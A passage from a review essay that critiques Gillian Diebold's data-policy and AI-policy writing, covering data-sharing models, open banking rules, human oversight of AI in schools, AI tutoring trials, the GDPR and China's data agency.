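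The technical barrier she identifies is the lack of common formats. Agencies measure smoke or drought in different ways, for instance, so researchers can't easily combine their figures. Standards can solve this. In 2005, Google and the transit agency for Portland, Oregon, developed a shared format for timetables, which let cities put their bus and train schedules into services such as Google Maps.

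The economic barrier is harder to overcome. A firm pays to clean, store and anonymize its data, while others get much of the benefit. If it anonymizes the data badly, it may also suffer for the mistake. Diebold cites AOL's 2006 release of its users' search records in a footnote. She calls the result a tragedy of the anticommons, in which too many owners each hold a piece of a dataset that would be valuable whole, and any of them can withhold their piece. In the better-known tragedy of the commons, too many people use a shared resource, such as a pasture, and ruin it.

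Her main example of the social barrier is inBloom, a platform for pooling school data that had more than $100 million in funding and support, led by the Gates Foundation. It was supposed to let schools combine incompatible records and make it easier for new software companies to enter the market. Parents and activists feared it would sell student data to advertisers, and its backers pulled out. Diebold blames hostility to data-driven education, but she also says the project had a "glaring lack of community dialogue." She wrote in her September report that inBloom shut down within a year of its launch, but in her October report that it "failed to launch."

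Diebold proposes data literacy programs that would, among other things, promote positive perceptions of data sharing. That approach treats distrust mainly as a misunderstanding. If inBloom failed because nobody consulted parents, a better lesson is to give them a say in who gets the data. The distrust also extends beyond the "privacy fanatics" she criticizes. A Pew poll cited in her 2022 report found that 81 percent of Americans thought the risks of data collection by companies outweighed the benefits.

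### Six ways to share

In *Exploring Data-Sharing Models to Maximize Benefits From Data*, Diebold (2023) compares six data-sharing arrangements that differ in who contributes the data, who holds it and who decides how it is used.

| Model | How it works | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership | Two parties share data under an agreement | 23andMe customers volunteer genetic and health data for research | Competitors worry about intellectual property |
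| Consortium | Members pool data for one another's use | Linguistic Data Consortium, founded in 1992 to share speech and text | Hoarding may pay better until enough members join |
| Trust | An independent trustee decides who may use the data, for the contributors' benefit | UK Biobank, with genetic data from over 500,000 people | Expensive, and can meet public resistance |
| Cooperative | Individuals pool their data and bargain over it together | Driver's Seat, which sells gig drivers' combined data to local governments and pays dividends | Each person's data is worth little |
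| Federated analysis | The analysis runs where the data is, and only combined results leave | Boehringer Ingelheim and Lifebit, using biobank data | High computing costs and few large examples |
| Cooperative research agreement | A government laboratory contributes data, staff or facilities, but no money, to a joint project | Cloud companies help distribute federal weather data | Each project needs its own negotiation |

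When 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, its customers' genetic data became one of the assets for sale. A trust, unlike a partnership, would have had a trustee with a legal duty to put the customers' interests first. But trusts are hardest to run for the underserved groups that might need them most. *How data governance technologies can democratize data sharing for community wellbeing* describes the technical complexity and legal risk these groups face when they try to share data, and warns against relying on technology alone to overcome these barriers.

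Federated analysis is one of several privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people learn from data without seeing all of it. Another is secure multiparty computation, which three hospitals could use to find their total number of cases of a rare disease without revealing their own counts. Each hospital splits its count into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Each then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the total, but none of them reveals any hospital's count.

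Diebold and Castro want national standards for such tools, which seems sensible, but the tools don't serve every group equally. Differential privacy, for example, adds random noise to published statistics so that nobody can confidently tell whether a particular person is in the data. For a simple count, the noise is as large for a small group as for a big one, so an error of 10 changes a count of 10,000 by 0.1 percent but a count of 20 by half. American Indians and Alaska Natives already often appear in datasets only as an asterisk, and the noise would make their numbers even less useful.

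### Two recommendations in 2026

Diebold and Castro wanted the government to keep funding a National Secure Data Service if its demonstration went well. The service is meant to help approved researchers link and use confidential records from different agencies. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 calls for a five-year demonstration, according to Madray's *An Overview of the National Secure Data Service Demonstration (NSDS-D)*. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) runs it and has overseen nearly 40 projects, according to NCSES's *Demonstration Projects*. A March 2026 overview by the National Secure Data Service (2026) lists a virtual enclave where approved users can work with restricted data. The service was still a demonstration in spring 2026, though more statistical agencies were taking part than ever. NCSES also counts 112 outreach presentations, meetings and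 briefings since 2024, but that number doesn't show whether researchers get data any faster.

Efforts to give consumers access to their bank records have gone less well. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires financial institutions to give customers their account data on request, subject to rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) (Congressional Research Service, *Access to Consumer Financial Data*). In May 2023, Diebold and Castro asked the bureau to finish those rules, and it did in October 2024. The first compliance deadline, April 1, 2026, passed without effect because a federal court had barred the bureau from enforcing the rule while the bureau reconsidered it (Cozen O'Connor, *Section 1033 Compliance Date*, 2026).

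The dispute is largely over whether banks can charge for access, which the 2024 rule prohibited. American Banker's *Court halts compliance with CFPB's final open banking rule* reports that the bureau, under new leadership, refused to defend the rule in court and began work on a replacement after JPMorganChase and other banks started charging fees. In August 2026 the bureau sent a new proposal to the White House for review, but Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) noted that the contents weren't yet public. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reported that the bureau was moving to lift the ban on fees.

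Fees would matter most to the borrowers Diebold had in mind. Someone without a credit history can use an app to show a lender the money going in and out of their bank account. If the bank charges for each request, the app's provider must absorb the fee or pass it on, and would probably stop serving customers with small accounts first.

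## Rules for AI and lessons from Europe and China

In the summer of 2023, Diebold began to write about rules for AI as well as for the data behind it. In three pieces from June and July, two of them about schools, she and her co-authors urged the government to expand the use of AI and opposed blanket restrictions on it. Her writing on Europe and China that year addresses the broader question of what a national data policy should contain.

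### A national AI strategy

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked for public comments on a planned national AI strategy in its *Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The Center for Data Innovation replied in its own *Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which Hodan Omaar, Sean Davis Jr. and Diebold signed without saying who wrote which answer. Davis worked at ITIF's clean energy center, so he probably wrote the answer on emissions. The passage on Boston's school buses is the easiest to connect with Diebold, because she used the same case in a commentary twelve days later.

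The three authors object to a privacy principle in OSTP's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which would limit data collection to "specific, narrow identified goals." They argue that developers couldn't have trained many of today's AI systems under strict data minimization. That is probably true, but it shows only that the rule would have limited AI development, not whether the people whose data went into those systems were treated fairly.

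Omaar, Davis and Diebold want regulators to control risky applications of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. Others had compared AI to civil aviation or nuclear weapons, which international agencies oversee. The three reply that AI is more like the ability to fly a plane or do nuclear physics, and that governments license pilots without asking to inspect their neural activity.

The comparison fails because a pilot's skill stays with one person, while anyone with a trained model's files can copy the model in minutes. Governments also restrict some knowledge; American law, for example, keeps nuclear weapon designs secret. There is also a practical problem if hundreds of products run on one general-purpose model, because a regulator who looks only at applications has to find the same flaw hundreds of times.

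Their other requests concern the government's own use of AI. They want each agency to write an AI strategy and consider appointing a chief AI officer, and they suggest a five-year plan for AI education. By contrast, EPIC (2023) asked OSTP for a strategy built around risks and rights instead of "aggressive adoption." The Center's position has changed little since then. Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to OSTP on Development of AI Action Plan* (2025) lists faster adoption first among its seven priorities.

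### When a person should check the machine

In May 2023, the U.S. Department of Education published *Artificial Intelligence and Future of Teaching and Learning*. It mainly recommended keeping a human in the loop in every educational use of AI, meaning that a person reviews the system's decisions or can override them. The department rejected "the notion of AI as replacing teachers" and wanted teachers and learners to decide what a pattern in the data means and what to do about it. Education Week (2023) explained that educators should know the limits of these systems and be free to disregard their conclusions. The department compared the kind of AI it wanted to an electric bike, whose rider stays in control but works less hard, and contrasted it with a robot vacuum, which cleans with nobody watching.

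Diebold (2023), in *The Department of Education Shouldn't Treat Human in the Loop*, argues that people do oversee a robot vacuum, because they decide where it runs and how it cleans. Standing over it while it works would defeat the purpose. She thinks much remedial and after-school work is similar. If a person had to take part in everything an AI tutor does, a child with no parent at home to help with homework might get no help.

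Part of this dispute is about who counts as "in the loop." The department counts learners among the people who should keep control, so a student who can ignore a tutor's hint is arguably in the loop already. But it also wants "teachers and other people" in the loop "whenever AI is applied," and a cautious school district could take that to mean staff, which would make Diebold's worry reasonable.

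Whether review is worth the time depends on what the system decides. In a trial in Sierra Leone, students and Google's Gemini exchanged 113,344 messages over about eight weeks. If half were Gemini's and a teacher spent ten seconds checking each of those, the checking would take about 157 hours, or six and a half hours per classroom. Most of Gemini's messages were guiding questions, and one bad question does little damage. Review is more worthwhile when the decision is whether to place a student in a remedial class, because a teacher makes few such decisions, each can affect a whole year, and the teacher may know that the student was ill on the day of the test.

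Even then, the reviewer needs time, some independent information and the authority to say no. If software is right 98 times in 100, a reviewer who approves everything will also be right 98 times in 100, and will soon have little reason to look closely. Case-by-case review also misses errors that appear only across many cases, such as the low scores that hospital software gave sick Black patients. An audit of the results by group would catch that error more cheaply than a person checking each patient. Diebold could have proposed audits, since the Center supports judging AI by its results, but she only asks policymakers not to favor human-in-the-loop approaches.

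Her main evidence is from Boston. In 2018, by her account, the school district proposed using an algorithm from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to plan bus routes and school start times. The old schedule, drawn up by hand, gave the later starts mostly to wealthier and whiter schools. The algorithm spread them evenly across the major racial groups. It would also have cut 50 of 650 buses and saved $5 million. Parents protested, and the district dropped the plan.

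This is good evidence that an algorithm can be fairer than the people it replaces, but poor evidence against human oversight, because parents stopped the plan, not a rule about humans in the loop. Some of those parents presumably faced a worse start time even if their group did better overall. In the comments to OSTP, Diebold and her co-authors draw a lesson that she left out of her commentary and that fits the department's position fairly well. They endorse the law professor Ellen Goodman's view that such systems gain legitimacy through "community engagement throughout the process," and they quote researchers who say the algorithm could have let the public choose among several trade-offs.

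Eedi, a learning software company, reports that AI tutoring with a human in the loop did better than human-only support in a 2025 trial in British secondary schools. This supports giving human tutors AI, but it doesn't show whether the AI would have done worse without them.

### Test scores and AI tutors

In *Declining Test Scores in the United States Signal the Need for AI*, Diebold (2023) responds to poor results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the federal government's main measure of what students know. She argues that American schools teach to the average student, that AI can fit lessons to each child, and that keeping things as they are is at least as risky as using AI. She wants the Department of Education to fund grants for AI in classrooms, particularly in schools with fewer resources.

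She also accuses the department of supporting the precautionary principle. This is unfair, because the department recommended preparing teachers to use AI and choosing uses that serve educational priorities. It wanted to set conditions on AI in schools, not delay it until every risk was dealt with.

The decline began before the pandemic, which Diebold treats as its main cause. *Why U.S. Test Scores Are in a 'Generation-Long Decline'* (2026), from Harvard's Center for Education Policy Research, describes a decade-long "learning recession," with the biggest losses among the lowest-achieving students. Math scores have climbed since 2022, but not enough to make up the loss. Reading scores have also fallen in other industrialized countries, according to Education Week's *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam* (2026). Andreas Schleicher, who directs education work at the OECD, suspects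 this is because students read less for pleasure and skim more on screens. If he is right, teaching to the average isn't the main cause, though AI tutors could still help.

Diebold had little evidence on AI tutors in 2023. She says that students who used MATHia, a Carnegie Learning program, did better in algebra, especially weaker students, but she gives no figures. She also mentions that the nonprofit Khan Academy had begun testing a tutor built on GPT-4. Researchers have since run randomized trials of AI tutors, including Khan Academy's.

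The most encouraging study is Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a trial in Sierra Leone that randomly assigned half of 48 math classrooms to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons. Teachers set the goals, wrote the opening prompts, had students work with Gemini in pairs and then led a discussion. Scores in these classrooms rose by 0.258 standard deviations relative to the others, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or very large.

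The trial compared ordinary lessons with a package of Gemini, tablets or computers, and a new lesson structure, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the AI. Google and Fab AI write that the intervention "is not a technological fix" and that the teachers' contributions were just as essential. This looks much more like the department's electric bike than a tutor that works alone.

Students who started with stronger math skills also gained more. The effect rose by 0.195 standard deviations for each standard deviation of initial math skill. On that estimate, a student one standard deviation below average would gain only about 0.06 standard deviations, while a student one above would gain about 0.45. This counts against Diebold's argument, because the weakest American students have lost the most.

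Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. They randomly assigned students to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial math sessions. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what Khan Academy achieves without AI. The gains were likely no larger partly because students rarely used Khanmigo. Philip Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat the issue is that most students don't use it as a tutor. LA School Report describes a different program in which students were supposed to spend an hour a week with an AI tutor but averaged about two minutes in one district and five in another.

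In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy founder Sal Khan emphasizes a larger number from the Tennessee trial, a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, which is the implied effect of a full year of active participation. This is a fair estimate of what the program might do for students who use it properly, but a poor guide to what a grant would buy, since a school can't count on every student to do so. It also doesn't separate the effect of the tutor from that of the ordinary practice exercises.

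Diebold calls the use of AI a "no-brainer" where it "can clearly help children learn," but neither trial is such a clear case. Oreopoulos and Low found little sign that the tutor added anything to ordinary practice software, and the larger gains that Google and Fab AI measured came in lessons that teachers planned and led.

Better models alone may not help much, because even an excellent AI tutor can't teach a student who doesn't use it. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal studied this problem in 83 government boarding schools in India in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*. They argue that learning software often disappoints because schools struggle to organize its use, and, as their title suggests, they found large gains from supervised support. Diebold's grants would therefore probably do more good if they paid for teachers' time as well as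 software. In tutoring, human supervision may matter more for getting students to work with the AI than for catching its mistakes.

### What European law allows

Diebold criticizes the GDPR more harshly than any other regulation. Diebold and Castro write that the law bars firms from using data for a new purpose without the user's prior consent, and so prohibits them from doing "anything new and innovative with data."

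The regulation is less strict than that. Article 6(4) allows a company to use data for a new purpose without fresh consent if that purpose is compatible with the original one. The company must consider, among other things, how closely the purposes are linked, how sensitive the data is, and how the new use might affect the people concerned. Article 5 generally treats scientific research and statistics as compatible purposes, provided there are safeguards. A shop that collected addresses for deliveries could probably use them to decide where to put a warehouse, but it would have trouble justifying selling them to an insurer.

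They also complain that the GDPR makes firms assess the risks of high-risk data processing but never its benefits. It's true that Article 35 doesn't require a separate account of benefits to individuals or society. But it does require firms to state their purposes and judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to them, which is hard to do without some idea of its benefits. A better complaint would be that companies have to decide for themselves whether a new purpose for data is compatible with the original one. This leaves them uncertain, because a regulator may disagree after they have built the product.

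Diebold was much more favorable to a European plan for better population statistics. The Center for Data Innovation's *Feedback to the European Commission on the Draft European Statistics* (2023) praises the draft law for its common definitions, data sharing between governments, faster updates and new data sources. It asks only that the law define the "hard-to-reach" groups it was supposed to cover.

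The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2458* (2025), defines these groups as those that face a real or perceived barrier to full and representative inclusion in statistics. Its preamble names homeless people, people with disabilities and stateless people, among others. It is unclear whether the Center's filing had any influence. Council of the European Union (2025) links the definition to the European Parliament's call for better coverage, and Parltrack shows that the Parliament's own text used the words "data divide."

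The law is also a problem for Diebold's case against data minimization. Its preamble says that data minimization should apply in full to the personal data behind these statistics, so Europe is trying to count missing groups without dropping the rule. Data minimization and better data on neglected groups are evidently compatible in at least one important case, though this doesn't prove that a company could achieve both, because governments can require the data they need by law.

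Diebold seems to have written nothing about the EU's AI Act, although it bears directly on her subject. None of the ten publications that ITIF lists for her between March and October 2023 concerns it. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some that schools use to admit or grade students. It attaches such duties to particular uses of AI, roughly as she, Omaar and Davis recommended to the White House. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

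### China's data agency

China announced its National Data Administration in 2023 to coordinate data sharing and build a digital economy. In *The United States Can Learn from China's New National Data Administration*, Diebold (2023) condemns Chinese surveillance and the state's seizure of companies' personal data, but she admires the coordination and the idea that data is an economic resource. She writes that American politicians mostly talk about privacy and urge companies to collect less data. She suggests that the Department of Health and Human Services partner with industry to share health data, and that the housing department work with developers on smart city technology.

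Diebold's argument assumes that a country can adopt China's coordination of data without its state control. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The People's Republic of Data* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. The commission, which advises Congress, finds that Beijing let companies make money from data only after it had the legal means to oversee them, and that pooling data for commerce also makes it easier for the state to use. CIGI's *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China's AI Strategy* draws the opposite lesson from Diebold's and urges Congress to forbid a unified dataset on Americans. The two proposals don't directly conflict, since Diebold wants agencies to share data but doesn't ask for a single database. However, keeping records in separate places matters less as they become easier to link.

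Diebold herself seems to have become less sure about the new agency. In April, she described it as an example of coordination that every country should follow, but by September, *Comparing Data Policy Priorities Around the World* (Diebold, 2023) described it as an example of using data policy for social control.

China's data market has grown since then, but it is hard to say by how much. The commission reports that official exchanges handled or registered about 20 percent of data transactions in 2024, up from under 5 percent in 2021, but warns that the trading figures are patchy and sometimes conflict. China now lets companies count data as an asset on their balance sheets, and by December 2025, 136 listed companies had recorded data assets totaling 3.8 billion renminbi, or about $560 million. Some did so partly to make their finances look stronger, so the total is weak evidence that the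 data is being used.

### A data strategy for the United States

In the September report, Diebold compares five governments and tells American policymakers to borrow from all of them instead of copying one.

| | What she finds useful | What she criticizes or would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treats data as a factor of production, like land or labor | Government access to nearly all data, and a duty to store data in the country |
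| India | Plans for public-interest datasets, and software that lets people give specific consent | Favors domestic firms, and past drafts required local storage |
| Singapore | Lets businesses use personal data without consent in some cases, and supplies template contracts for sharing | Individuals can sue, and there is no policy for producing new data |
| United Kingdom | Opens public data to industry, and lets firms test products under supervision | No policy for producing new data |
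| European Union | Shared "data spaces" in fields such as health and energy | The GDPR's restrictions, limits on transfers abroad, and no policy for producing new data |

Some of these entries are unreliable. Diebold writes that India had not yet passed a general privacy law, but it passed one in August 2023, a few weeks before her report came out. She says that the EU prohibits data transfers to any country without equivalent rules, but the GDPR also permits them under safeguards such as standard contracts. She credits India with a policy for producing data based on a draft, but does not credit the EU, which also had a draft law, on population statistics. The Center had praised that draft in March, partly because it could lead to new datasets.

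The American strategy she proposes has three parts. Congress would pass a national privacy law without a data minimization requirement or a private right of action, much like the one she called for in 2022 with Castro and Dascoli. A new National Data Foundation would invest in data as the government invests in science, set technical standards and coordinate the collection of new data. And the United States would oppose restrictions on moving data across borders.

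Diebold should have reconsidered her view of lawsuits in light of Singapore's privacy law, which she presents as more balanced than the GDPR. That law lets individuals sue if they suffer loss or damage directly because of a violation. Such a rule would exclude cases like the Illinois suit over Walmart's palm scanners, in which nobody claimed an injury, while still letting people recover real losses. Diebold describes this right but doesn't explain why the United States should do without it.

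The National Data Foundation is the most original part of the plan and also the vaguest. Diebold gives no budget for it and doesn't say whether it could require anyone to share data. China's experience suggests that the power to require sharing matters. The commission found that private firms there have hesitated to take part even with official exchanges and favorable accounting rules, and that government agencies and state-owned companies supplied most of the data sold on the Guiyang exchange as of 2023. An American foundation that relied on voluntary sharing would probably get plenty of data from public agencies and much less from the companies whose data Diebold most wants to make available.
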